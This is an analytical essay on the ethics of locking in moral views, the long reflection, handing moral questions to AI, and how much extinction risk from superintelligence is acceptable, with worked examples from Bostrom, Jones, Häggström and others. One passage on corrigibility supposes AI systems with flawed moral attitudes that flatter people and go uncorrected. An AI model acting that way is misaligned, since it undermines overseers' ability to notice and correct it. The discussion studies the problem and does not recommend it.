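Suppose a government could permanently build one of two moral views into the AI systems that will make most of its decisions. It thinks the two views are equally likely to be right. If it commits now, the result is worth 10 if it picked the right view and 0 if it didn't, so 5 on average. If it waits, and people later have an 80% chance of choosing correctly, the result is worth 8 on average, minus whatever is lost because of the delay. Waiting is better only if that loss is less than 3.

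If reflection is no better than chance, later people will also get 5 on average, so the government gains nothing by waiting and still loses value from the delay. More generally, if later people choose correctly with probability *r*, waiting is better when the loss from delay is less than 10*r* − 5. Even if later people were certain to choose correctly, waiting would justify a loss of no more than 5, the value of moral information in this example. In *Information and the concept of option value*, Hanemann (1989) finds a similar limit in the economic model, where option value can't exceed the value of information.

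The government's confidence matters too. If the government were 90% sure of one view, committing to that view would be worth 9 on average, so it would see no reason to wait for people who get the answer right 80% of the time.

Waiting also keeps the choice open only if nobody else makes it first. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a dictator will take over during the delay and impose something worth 0. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, and the government would do slightly better to pick a view at random today.

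### What delay costs

People with different ethical views will put different numbers into this example. Total utilitarians have the least reason to worry about delay itself. Commenting on Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), Toby Ord says he calculates that humanity has at most millions of years before it starts to lose an appreciable share of what the future could hold. If he is right, a total utilitarian would lose almost nothing by taking a century to think, and she should accept that delay for even a small gain in reliability, provided the risk of extinction doesn't rise in the meantime.

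Someone who counts only people alive now will object more strongly to delaying advanced AI than someone who also counts future people. Everyone who dies during the delay misses the benefits, and if the delay outlasts everyone alive today, nobody she counts will benefit. She might want a government to keep its options open for five years but not for five hundred. A prioritarian gives extra weight to the worse off, so if advanced AI would mostly have helped the very poor, she will consider its delay a greater loss than a utilitarian would.

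Advice to preserve options doesn't help much when acting and waiting both eliminate some. Deontologists also care whether people are committing a wrong while they wait. MacAskill raises the possibility that it is wrong to own a being with moral status even if it enjoys its life and wants to do its work. If so, and if some AI systems are such beings, spending a century deciding what rights to give them would mean enslaving them for that century. But giving them full rights at once, including the vote, would be hard to undo, because they could soon outnumber human voters. The OECD describes the same problem in climate policy, where acting means spending money that can't be recovered and waiting allows irreversible warming.

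Contractualists can object to lock-in on behalf of the people who will have to live under it. Those people could reasonably reject a principle that lets one generation settle such questions permanently. But anyone harmed by delaying the decision also has a complaint, and a contractualist has to compare the two.

Common-sense morality includes a good deal of humility about the future, but most people also want to permanently rule out some options. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish its protection of human dignity. Few people regret that this limits later Germans' choices, and hardly anyone would want a ban on slavery to expire every ten years so that voters could reconsider it. If people are sure enough that something is wrong, they see little value in keeping the option to do it.

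Even people who are certain of views that others reject can have a reason to support premise 3. A woman who is certain that her religion is true might value locking it in at 10, but she may not get to choose. If four equally strong groups compete to lock in their own views, her group has a one in four chance of winning, so the contest is worth 2.5 to her. If she thinks there is a 40% chance that later generations will adopt her religion, keeping options open is worth 4. But Rawls warned about this kind of reason, which would disappear if one group became strong enough to win.

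### When later people may not care

People with suffering-focused views have a particular reason to doubt the value of keeping options open. Suppose one of them thinks there is only a 30% chance that later generations will give suffering the weight it deserves. Even if waiting does no harm, she would prefer a coin toss that gives her view a 50% chance now.

She has some evidence for her pessimism. Bentham's Bulldog expects people to find it easier to end factory farming, which most already dislike, than to do anything about the starvation, disease and predation that wild animals suffer, because most people want to keep nature as it is. If our descendants took that attitude to other planets, they could spread wild animal suffering without thinking they had done anything wrong. MacAskill notes that on certain suffering-focused and environmentalist views, the only good outcome might be to leave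 most of the reachable universe alone forever. Someone with such a view would want a permanent ban on settling it and would see keeping the option open as mostly a danger.

However, she has to compare later decision-makers with the people who would lock in a choice today. If she thinks there is only a 10% chance that today's decision-makers would give suffering its proper weight, deciding now is worth 1 to her and waiting is worth 3. People with suffering-focused views are a small minority, so this case is probably closer to their actual position. They can support keeping options open in general while trying to close the few that could lead to suffering on a vast scale.

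### The long reflection

Some philosophers would like humanity to keep its largest options open for a very long time. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* quotes the Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, which describes a long reflection as a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which civilisation works out what is ultimately of value. It would decide on something as irreversible as spreading to the stars only afterwards. Hanson's *'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea* (2021) quotes Ord as suggesting it might last centuries or more, and MacAskill as suggesting perhaps a million years.

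The case for preserving options starts from how often people have been wrong about morality. MacAskill points out that since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or other great wrongs, and that often even the victims didn't see them as wrong. Our generation is very unlikely to be the first with no such blind spots.

Ord finds hope in the great moral progress people have made over the past three thousand years, even though few of them were free to think about moral questions. He believes that if we remove the traps we could get stuck in and allow enough time, we should find the answers. He wouldn't set up a formal procedure for this, since past progress came from a messy mixture of philosophy, politics, religion and civil society.

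Ord says he meant all this to happen before anyone builds superintelligence. In the meantime, people could develop narrower, safer tools, such as programs that prove theorems, and adopt riskier technologies once they had found low-risk versions.

Hanson thinks the idea is spectacularly bad. Large changes in a society mostly come from many small choices that push in the same direction, and within a few decades the result can be extremely hard to reverse. For example, nobody decided that most of humanity should live in cities, but it would be very hard to move everyone back to the countryside. Preventing all such changes for centuries would require far more control over ordinary life than preventing a nuclear war, and Hanson says this would deserve the name "world government".

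He also doubts that the reflection would end. People who grew up in a static world of moral discussion might come to think it ideal. If ending the period required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to end it, and humanity would lose the options the period was meant to preserve.

Ord replies that Hanson is attacking a straw man, because neither he nor MacAskill has proposed a ban on all new technology. They are concerned with radical steps such as building superintelligence or settling the galaxy. This answers the part of the objection about ordinary social change, but it is a weaker answer to the part about control. To stop everyone on Earth from building superintelligence for a thousand years, some authority would have to outlast every government that has ever existed and keep watching as computers got cheaper. Stocker makes the related point that people may have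 to make irreversible political decisions before the long reflection can begin, just to make the world safe enough for it. Someone who objects to domination might decide that the long reflection is worse than a quick mistake.

Even a reflection that stayed voluntary and ended on time might not improve people's judgement. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that restrictions on physical progress could weaken the rationality and the capacity for moral progress that the plan depends on. If this weakening lowered the chance of a correct choice from 80% to 60%, waiting would be worthwhile only if the loss from waiting were less than 1.

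People may also learn less if they wait without trying anything. Hanemann (1985) explains in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed what he calls independent learning, in which information arrives over time whether or not anyone develops the land. Some moral knowledge doesn't seem to arrive that way. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* imagines a teenager who is sure she wants to be a doctor, trains for ten years, and finds in her first month at work that she hates it. She might not have learned this from more years of thinking at school. The commenter suggests that a society should move forward in small steps, see what happens, and discuss what to do next. This is much less static than the waiting Hanson attacks, and it preserves options only if each step is small enough to reverse.

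Dai himself doubts that time to think is the main thing people lack. He would replace the long reflection with a "long self-correction", because he thinks humans are still too flawed to build powerful AI. He says, for example, that we are bad at philosophy, don't realise how bad, and care a great deal about status but rarely admit it. Ord wants humanity to make itself safe from catastrophe first and reflect afterwards. Dai thinks humanity can't be safe until most of the correction is done, since flawed people could take a wrong turn early on or end the process too soon out of overconfidence. Like Ord, he rests his hope on humanity's past moral progress, which he finds mysterious. One commenter finds it less mysterious, arguing that technology made decency easier and more visible, and that our treatment of animals shows how little people have changed underneath. If the commenter is right,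 there is less reason to expect another thousand years to help.

### Leaving the question to others

Many people hope to prevent disasters now and leave the hard moral questions to wiser successors, who may be our descendants or AI systems. This resembles, on a smaller scale, a thousand years of reflection, which few governments will plan for.

Later people will know more facts, but they may not agree about what matters. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that people with different values agree today partly because they all want the same useful things, such as health and wealth. Someone who thinks well-being is pleasure and someone who thinks it is getting what you want will both build a hospital. But a civilisation that could design new minds might have to choose between filling a planet with constantly blissful beings who want nothing in particular and filling it with beings who get what they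 want but feel very little. People who hold either view could regard the other's preferred planet as almost worthless.

They compare moral reflection to a walk. Two people who walk ten metres from the same spot will still be close together, whatever directions they choose, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. If each moves at random, the average distance between them grows with the square root of the time, so reflecting for a hundred times as long would leave them ten times as far apart on average. Moral reflection presumably isn't random, but anyone who expects people to converge has to explain what would bring their views together. Present agreement about hospitals is poor evidence that anything will.

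Successors would also have to act on what they found. Bentham's Bulldog notes that many people who come to believe they ought to stop eating meat, or give more to charity, don't do it. He finds it hard to imagine world leaders complying if AI advisers told them to fill the universe with happy digital minds. In the example with two moral views, *r* is the chance that successors will find the right view and adopt it. If they have a 90% chance of finding it, and a 60% chance of adopting it once found, *r* is 54%, and waiting is worthwhile only if the loss from waiting is less than 0.4.

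People can test an AI system's bridge design by whether the bridge stands, and its forecasts by whether they come true. If they let AI systems do their moral thinking as well, they would have no such test for how far to trust a moral intuition that conflicts with a good theory, or how seriously to take a strange argument about infinite value. A system could be excellent at engineering, have no wish to harm anyone, and still start from attitudes to these questions that its makers would reject if they understood them.

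Asking the system to check its own attitudes doesn't solve the problem, because it would use those same attitudes to check them. If it hands the question to a more advanced successor that it has helped to train, the successor may start with the same attitudes. A system might promise to do whatever a wiser version of itself would want, but define "wiser" by its present theory of rational belief. If it later abandoned that theory, the promise would still bind it to the old one. So people who want to leave moral philosophy to AI must get some of it right in the first systems they trust.

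The usual reply is that those systems needn't start with the right attitudes if they are corrigible, meaning that they let people correct, retrain or switch them off. If their moral reasoning went wrong, people could notice and change it. This is a good reason to build corrigible systems, and it makes the requirement on the first ones much less demanding. Their initial attitudes would only need to be sound enough for people to recognise the remaining mistakes.

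But corrigibility relies on humans to make the corrections, and Dai gives the belief that it is enough to make AI safe as an example of humanity's over-optimism about partial solutions. People are easy to flatter and to persuade with plausible philosophy. If a whole generation had discussed ethics mainly with a few AI systems, its members might share the systems' mistakes and so fail to notice them. In the example, corrigibility prevents the immediate commitment that is worth 5 on average, but it does not by itself raise the later chance of success to 80%.

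A defender of deferral can still argue that advice from a careful AI system could improve a government's decision about the status of digital minds if the alternative is a hurried vote, even if nobody can prove that the system's philosophy is sound. This argument seems right for decisions that people can revisit, but it is much weaker as a case for letting the system make a permanent decision itself.

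### Survival is not enough on some views

MacAskill argues that even if humanity survives and keeps its options open, it may still miss most of the value it could have achieved. He measures a future against the best feasible one, which is roughly what humanity would get if things went exceptionally well. As an illustration, he supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and that if it survives, the future will be 10% as good as the best feasible one. Removing all the risk to survival would add a 20% chance of a future worth 10% of the best feasible value, an expected gain of 2%. Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would add the other 90% with a probability of 80%, an expected gain of 72%, which is 36 times as much.

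These numbers are close to MacAskill's own views. He puts the expected value of the future, if we survive, at 5 to 10% of what it could be. But he thinks it may be harder to improve good futures than to prevent disasters, and says only that the two deserve similar priority.

A future could sound close to ideal and still score low overall, which may explain the surprisingly low estimate. The value of a future might depend on several factors multiplied together, so that one very low score makes the total low. A future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on five factors and 0.03 on a sixth has an average score of 0.78, but the product is only about 0.02. The essays describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people, with no war and very little animal suffering. Such a future might still treat digital minds badly, and its citizens might never notice anything wrong.

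How serious this worry is depends on one's moral view. MacAskill and Moorhouse call a view "fussy" if only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, and "easygoing" if a wide range does. Total utilitarianism is very fussy. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so even an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of what a total utilitarian hopes for. She would also want people to use nearly all those galaxies in whatever way produces the most well-being, which may look nothing like a common-sense utopia.

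Someone who thinks that extra value matters less and less as the total grows, up to some limit, can still be hard to satisfy. If the limit applies to the whole universe, and the universe contains many other civilisations, then humanity adds only a tiny fraction of the total. Over so small a range, each extra unit of value matters almost as much as the last, so in practice she is as hard to satisfy as a total utilitarian. If the limit applies only to what humanity adds, and she counts good and bad things separately, a vast civilisation could fall short because it used one part in 10²² of its resources badly.

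MacAskill and Moorhouse find one clearly easygoing kind of view, which subtracts the bad from the good and then puts a low limit on the net value humanity can add. They think it is implausible because it implies that a future with a million galaxies of misery, and just enough happy galaxies to cancel them out, would become mostly great if one happy solar system were added.

Their survey covers only views that can rank every possible future and assign each a value, so it leaves out much of what contractualists and many deontologists believe. A contractualist would say that nobody in the common-sense utopia has a complaint about the empty galaxies. Someone who counts only people alive now would probably think this utopia is close to ideal, unless AI could make those people's lives thousands of times better still. So the claim that humanity could survive with its options open and still miss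 almost all the value it could achieve depends mainly on impersonal views on which either more good lives always make the future better or small flaws can outweigh great goods.

People who accept premise 3 could therefore react very differently to a treaty that permanently confined humanity to the solar system to prevent a war over space. Someone with an easygoing view might gladly sign it, since she would lose little that she cares about. A total utilitarian would consider it almost as bad as extinction, while someone with a suffering-focused view might strongly favor it. They might all accept a version that expired after thirty years.

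## How much risk is acceptable

An expiring treaty lets people postpone a moral question, but a company with a powerful AI model ready to release must decide how much risk is acceptable. The legislators behind the audit bill must decide this too, since they left the risk threshold out. People who all think a catastrophe would be terrible have proposed limits on its probability ranging from near certainty to far less than one in a million.

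### Launching now or never

The highest limits on acceptable risk come from comparing the risk of AI with the risk of ordinary death. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day, and that the rest of us will die within decades unless medicine advances a great deal. He thinks building superintelligence is more like having a risky operation for a disease that will otherwise kill you than like playing Russian roulette, as some writers have suggested.

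His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. He supposes that if superintelligence works as hoped, medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year. If that rate never rose, they would live roughly another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

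Let *x* be the chance that launching kills everyone at once. Launching raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which means that *x* must be less than 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The general version uses the fact that people with a constant yearly death rate *m* live for 1/*m* years on average. Let *m*₀ be the death rate without superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be how good a year of life is in each case. Launching is better if (1 − *x*)*q*₁/*m*₁ is greater than *q*₀/*m*₀, which gives

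*x* < 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀)

If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. If it also made every year twice as good, the limit would be 67%.

The 97% figure comes from valuing 1,400 years of life 35 times as much as 40. Few people think about their own lives this way. As Bostrom says, most would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. If someone thinks 1,400 years are worth *k* times as much as 40, the highest risk she should accept is 1 − 1/*k*. With a curve that Bostrom takes from health economics, *k* is about 14 and the limit is still 93%. But if *k* is 2, the limit is 50%, and if she thinks the longer life is only a tenth better, it is 9%. Some people think that seventy good years are about enough. Bostrom replies that they may be thinking of old age as it is now, with its pain and loneliness,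 and that they might feel differently if they were healthy and their friends were still alive.

Discounting future years affects the limit more than this curve does. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the limit falls from 97% to 44% and starts to vary a lot between people. Someone who expects to live another 8 years should accept a risk of up to 80%, while someone who expects another 60 should accept only 34%. The old, ill and poor generally have less to lose from a gamble and more to gain, so a prioritarian will probably accept more risk than a utilitarian if both count only people alive now.

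### Growth against extinction

AI might also make people much richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) asks how much risk of human extinction that would justify. He imagines a planner who can run a powerful AI system for *T* years. Each year, the system raises consumption by a proportion *g* and brings a chance *δ* of extinction. To keep the model simple, he assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once and that survivors enjoy their new wealth forever.

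If consumption starts at *c*₀, it ends at *c* = *c*₀*e*<sup>*gT*</sup>, and the chance of survival is *e*<sup>−*δT*</sup>. The planner wants to maximise *e*<sup>−*δT*</sup>*u*(*c*), where *u*(*c*) is the utility of consuming *c* and death has a utility of zero. Running the system a little longer lowers the chance of survival at the proportional rate *δ*. It raises utility at the proportional rate *gcu*′(*c*)/*u*(*c*), where *u*′(*c*) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. She should stop when these are equal, which is when

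*u*(*c*)/(*cu*′(*c*)) = *g*/*δ*

The left side is the value of a year of life divided by what a person consumes in a year. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so the left side is now about 6. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk each year, the right side is 10. The planner should therefore keep using AI until people are so rich that they value a year of life at ten times what they consume in a year.

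How long this takes depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With logarithmic utility, which has a curvature of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. If we set today's consumption at 1, the value of a year of life is then 6 + log *c*. It reaches 10 when log *c* is 4, which means consumption is about 55 times today's level. That takes 40 years at 10% growth, and the chance of extinction over those 40 years is 1 − *e*<sup>−0.4</sup>, or about one in three.

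With a curvature of 2, utility is 7 − 1/*c*, which can never exceed 7 however rich people get. The value of a year of life is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption has risen by only 57%. The planner should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a total risk of about 4%.

| Curvature | Years of running the AI | Final consumption (today = 1) | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
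| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 54.6 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, *g*/*δ* is 5, which is below 6, so the planner should never turn the system on at any of these curvatures. With logarithmic utility, she accepts a one in three chance of extinction when the yearly risk is 1%, but none when it is 2%.

All these planners are utilitarians, but they disagree about how much good it does to make rich people richer, which is at least partly a question of fact. So even if everyone were a utilitarian, some could still set the limit at 4% and others at 33%.

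With a curvature of 2, even infinite wealth would only raise utility from 6 to 7, so it couldn't justify a risk above one in seven (about 14%). Ordinary economic growth would bring part of that gain even without AI. Jones's fuller model accounts for this by assuming 2% growth without AI and a single risk at the start, which lowers the limit to about 7%. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) adds 2% growth to the simpler model, and in one case the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15.

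Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more than faster growth does. In the fuller model with a curvature of 2, a planner offered 10% growth should accept a risk of up to 4.9%. If AI would also halve the death rate, so that people lived for 200 years on average instead of 100, she should accept up to 29%. A rich person gains little from more consumption, but the value of extra years of life doesn't diminish in the same way, and they are the same kind of good as the years she risks losing.

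In Jones's model, total utilitarians accept less risk if AI only makes people richer, because they care about the distant future, but they accept more if AI also lengthens lives. If AI would make people infinitely rich, with a curvature of 2, giving the future much more weight lowers the limit from 7% to 3%. If AI would also halve the death rate, the same change raises the limit from 30% to 91%, because many more generations would enjoy longer lives. The increase assumes the planner must choose between AI now and no AI ever. If people could develop the same medicine more safely a century later, a total utilitarian would have little reason to accept the risk of getting it now.

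Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, get much lower limits for some planners. With AI-driven growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, their planner should accept an immediate extinction risk of up to 45% if utility is logarithmic (a curvature of 1). The limit falls to 0.28% with a curvature of 1.5, and to about 0.001% with a curvature of 2. They prefer a curvature above 1 and conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

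The lowest limit, 0.001%, seems to come mostly from setting utility at zero for someone who can barely survive. The results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times as much as that person. With a curvature of 2, they would gain almost nothing from getting richer, and would value a year of life at about 47,000 times what they consume in a year. Jones sets that figure at 6 to match what Americans pay for safety, so his 4% limit is probably more realistic. His limits are higher if people live longer, so the 0.001% shouldn't reassure anyone who expects AI to cure ageing.

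### The same odds with survivors

In a footnote, Bostrom says that *x* could also stand for the share of humanity that dies when superintelligence is launched. One reader asked what would follow if we took this literally. If the launch were certain to kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and the other 3% would live for 1,400 years, the average would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, which is more than 40. On the simple model, this is as good as a 97% risk of killing everyone, but almost anyone would call it mass murder.

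The reader then argued that the original gamble is even worse. The 240 million survivors of the massacre could have children and rebuild, while the gamble would probably leave nobody alive. So anyone who thinks the massacre is monstrous and cares even slightly about future generations should reject the gamble too.

Bostrom replied that his model shows only when launching would raise life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. He added that we might have reason to treat killing people differently from letting technology advance, even if the results were the same. He also said that some people object to the massacre because it leaves the survivors so much better off than everyone else.

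These are fair points, but the one about letting technology advance defends a legislator more than a developer. A legislator who doesn't ban superintelligence allows other people to take a risk, whereas the company that launches it takes the risk itself, and if everyone dies, the company will have killed them. A deontologist who wouldn't carry out the massacre is unlikely to launch superintelligence either.

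The appeal to future generations also needs more than slight concern to change the limit by much. Suppose each person alive cares about humanity's future as much as about having *F* more years of life herself. If humanity would have about the same future with or without superintelligence, provided the launch doesn't kill everyone, launching is better when

(1 − *x*)(1,400 + *F*) > 40 + *F*

which gives a limit of 1,360/(1,400 + *F*). If *F* is 100, the limit is still 91%. It falls to 49% if *F* is 1,400, and to 1% only if *F* is about 135,000. Someone who counts 10³⁵ possible future lives of a hundred years each has an *F* of about 10²⁷, and her limit is about one in a trillion trillion. The views therefore disagree about the acceptable risk by a factor of nearly a trillion trillion, even if they agree on every fact about AI.

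A total utilitarian would accept more risk from superintelligence if going without it were also dangerous. If pandemics, wars and other dangers bring a 0.1% chance of extinction every year, humanity has about a 10% chance of dying out within a century. A superintelligence that removed those dangers could then be worth a risk of several percent, even to someone who cares mainly about the distant future. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and thinks selfish people should accept even more.

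Another critic objected to counting only people alive now. If an earlier generation had reasoned this way, the critic said, it would have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. For example, a medieval king's alchemists might have offered him an elixir with a 5% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years of life and a 95% chance of poisoning the whole world. The expected lifespan would have been 70 years, so by this reasoning he should have used it, and we would probably never have been born.

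Bostrom defends his approach by saying that he doesn't think the person-affecting view is the whole truth about ethics. He says it might be one part of a more complicated view, or one of several theories represented in a "moral parliament", where delegates for each theory bargain over what to do. He thinks it helps to work out what each part implies before combining them. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers and says he left the impersonal analysis for later work that he might never do.

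Working out one theory at a time is a good method, and it answers the charge that he told governments to accept a 97% risk. But it means we can't use the 97% figure to decide anything until somebody has worked out the other theories. For example, if a parliament gives a third of its seats to people who accept a 20% risk and the rest to people who don't, it will vote against the launch.

### Gambling with other people's lives

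A patient who has a risky operation has agreed to it. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines that you are in a taxi with two family members when a bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would say no, but the driver asked first. Writing shortly before the release of GPT-5, Häggström points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives such a release might put at risk.

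In *Full speed ahead!*, he made a similar complaint about Bostrom's paper, which he says doesn't contain a word about consent. He also guesses that most people would refuse to accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster for the prospect of living to a thousand. He has no survey to support this, but common-sense morality does treat risking your own life very differently from risking a stranger's.

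It's hard to turn this into a rule. A ban on exposing others to any risk of death without their permission would rule out driving, and giving everyone affected by a project a veto would let one person stop any dam, vaccine or power station. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that anything less than a veto shouldn't be called "informed consent", because people can't opt out. Häggström accepts this, so he asks for democratic consent instead, and in his later essay he suggests a solid majority of the world's population.

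If 70% of people voted to launch superintelligence, they would be risking the lives of 2.4 billion people who hadn't agreed. Most people think a majority is allowed to raise everyone's taxes or take a country to war, and some deontologists will see the launch as the same kind of decision. Other deontologists will say that a majority can't waive a minority's right to life. A utilitarian needn't care about the vote in itself, although she might think it a useful check on a company that exaggerates the benefits.

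Hansson has also suggested a more practical test, under which we may expose a person to a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Traffic can pass this test because drivers endanger one another and everyone gets to travel. Launching superintelligence would pass only if the people who bore the risk also shared in the benefits.

Bostrom's 1,400 years is an average, so it doesn't show how unequally the gains might be shared. Suppose only a tenth of humanity gets the new medicine. Average life expectancy after a successful launch is then 176 years, and the limit on the simple model is still 77%. But the other nine tenths will live no longer than before, so unless AI benefits them in some other way, any added risk is a pure loss for them and their limit is zero.

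### Before or after the harm

Contractualists have to decide whether to compare people's complaints before or after anyone knows who will be harmed. T. M. Scanlon argued in *What We Owe to Each Other* that we should give full weight in advance to the complaint of whoever will end up being killed, however unlikely her death is. On this approach, we owe her reasonable care, but we needn't give up every activity that might go wrong.

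Johann Frick defends comparing complaints beforehand. In one of his examples, a million children will die unless they get one of two vaccines. One will certainly save every child but leave each with a permanent limp. The other gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. If we judge afterwards, about a thousand children will have died so that the rest could walk normally, and a dead child's complaint is stronger than a complaint about a limp. If we judge beforehand, every parent might reasonably prefer the riskier vaccine for her own child, so no child has a complaint against it.

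A contractualist who judges a launch by people's prospects beforehand can end up much closer to Bostrom than most people would expect. If launching superintelligence improves everyone's prospects, nobody has a complaint about it. Contractualists compare complaints one by one, so the highest acceptable risk depends on whoever has the most to lose rather than on the average person. With a 3% discount rate, that limit is 34% if the healthiest people expect another 60 years, compared with 44% for the average person. It falls to zero if some people gain nothing from the launch, and it may also be very low for someone who has no wish to live for centuries.

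The two approaches handle the massacre differently. If the victims are chosen at random, everyone has a 3% chance of a very long life beforehand, as in the gamble, so a contractualist who judges beforehand has trouble explaining why the massacre is wrong. One who judges afterwards can point out that nearly eight billion people will certainly die, and that each of them has a stronger complaint than a survivor would have about living an ordinary life instead of a very long one.

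Judging afterwards works less well for the risk of extinction itself. We can be almost sure that somebody will die because of a vaccine or an airline, but a 1% risk of extinction leaves a 99% chance that nobody will. If we ignore how unlikely the deaths are, the complaint against a one-in-a-trillion risk is as strong as the complaint against a one-in-two risk, and we could never do anything that might conceivably end the world. If we allow for how unlikely they are, we have to decide how much weight to give the probability, which brings back the question of how much risk is too much. Scanlon's idea of reasonable care seems more useful here, because it lets us condemn a company for skipping a cheap safety test even if we haven't agreed on an acceptable level of risk.

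### Aircraft and reactors

Governments already set numerical limits on risk in other industries, far below the 97% in Bostrom's simplest model or even the 4% that Jones gets with a curvature of 2. Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe require the chance of any equipment failure that would destroy an airliner to be about one in a billion per hour of flight. The American nuclear regulator aims to keep each reactor's annual chance of serious core damage below one in 10,000, and most such accidents would kill few people or none.

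Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public. Its limit for workers is ten times higher, perhaps partly because they have some choice about taking the job. The 1% yearly risk in Jones's example is a hundred times the public limit. Even a risk of one in 10,000 would mean 800,000 expected deaths a year if it applied to everyone on Earth.

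The same regulator judges large accidents separately, and regards a chance above one in 5,000 a year of an accident at a single site killing 50 or more people as intolerable. If we lowered that limit in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for killing eight billion people would be about one in 800 billion a year. The regulator never meant its rule to apply at that scale, but the calculation gives some idea of how unusual it would be to accept a 1% risk of extinction.

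Bostrom could reasonably reply that airline passengers don't stand to gain another 1,360 years of life. Patients accept risks in heart surgery that they would never accept on a flight, because the surgery does more for them. Safety limits also partly reflect what engineers can achieve at a reasonable cost. So one in a billion isn't the right limit for everything.

The comparison does show how much evidence other industries need. To be 95% confident that something fails less than once in a million tries, you need about three million tries without a failure. Engineers can test engine parts that often, but nobody can launch superintelligence three million times. Bostrom models a series of safety tests that can distinguish a terrible system from one that isn't obviously terrible, but usually can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk. With tests like these, no developer could show that a system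 met a legal limit of one in a million, so the limit would amount to a ban.

Häggström thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release anything, and that so far they have failed to. He compares them to the physicists who checked, before the first nuclear test in 1945, whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicists found this very unlikely but recommended further work, and the test went ahead. We now know that ignition was impossible, but the people in charge didn't know that then.

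### Too high or low enough

It's hard to name a risk that every view would reject. A strict negative utilitarian, or a total utilitarian who expects happier AI successors, might not object even to certain human extinction. Someone who counts only years of life among people alive now can accept almost any risk short of certainty, as long as the possible gain in lifespan is large enough.

Most people with the other views would reject even a risk far below 97%, including most deontologists, contractualists who judge risks after the fact, and nearly everyone with common-sense views. I think almost all of them would refuse to let a private company take a 10% chance of killing everyone. But not all the views agree, because a person-affecting utilitarian who expected AI to cure ageing could accept a 10% risk quite easily if the alternative was never having AI.

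Risks that are acceptable on every view are easier to find, as long as they are small enough. Häggström wouldn't object to a one in 10³⁰ chance that an AI model would end civilisation, because he thinks he takes a bigger one whenever he crosses a street. A total utilitarian who counts 10³⁵ future lives would still see an expected loss of 100,000 lives, so she would want some benefit in return.

Even a one-in-a-million risk of extinction is controversial. It amounts to 8,000 expected deaths among people alive now, which Häggström considers a great many for a single product, although he won't say that taking such a risk is always wrong. He doubts that we should rely on expected values when the chance is tiny and the loss is enormous. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept a 2% chance that AI development causes extinction, because so much else threatens humanity and AI might save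 us from it. Häggström warns against applying that kind of threshold to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would have less than a 50% chance of surviving 35 of them.

People with different ethical views can agree more easily on a change in risk than on a fixed limit. If a new system would lower both each person's chance of dying early and humanity's chance of extinction, almost everyone has reason to accept it, though a deontologist might still want people to have a say. If a company could cut a 20% risk to 1% by working on its model for another year, almost everyone has reason to make it do so. Even someone who counts only people alive now would be accepting a 2.5% chance of dying during that year to avoid a much larger one.

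## When to pause and for how long

Suppose the company that spent a year cutting its risk from 20% to 1% could spend a second year cutting it to 0.5%. Someone who cares mostly about humanity's long-term survival would probably wait again, but someone who counts only people alive now would probably launch, because more of those people would die during the year than the extra safety could be expected to save.

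### Ten million years

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) asked how much delay a total utilitarian should accept. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, more than ten trillion possible lives are lost for every second that humanity delays settling them, which seems to be an overwhelming reason to hurry.

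He drew the opposite conclusion because galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a tiny fraction of what humanity could achieve, while extinction wastes all of it. He calculated that a total utilitarian should accept a delay of over ten million years to cut the risk of such a permanent loss by one percentage point.

That figure assumes that waiting adds no risk of its own. If the background extinction risk is 0.1% a year, ten years of waiting add about one percentage point of risk, which cancels the one-point reduction.

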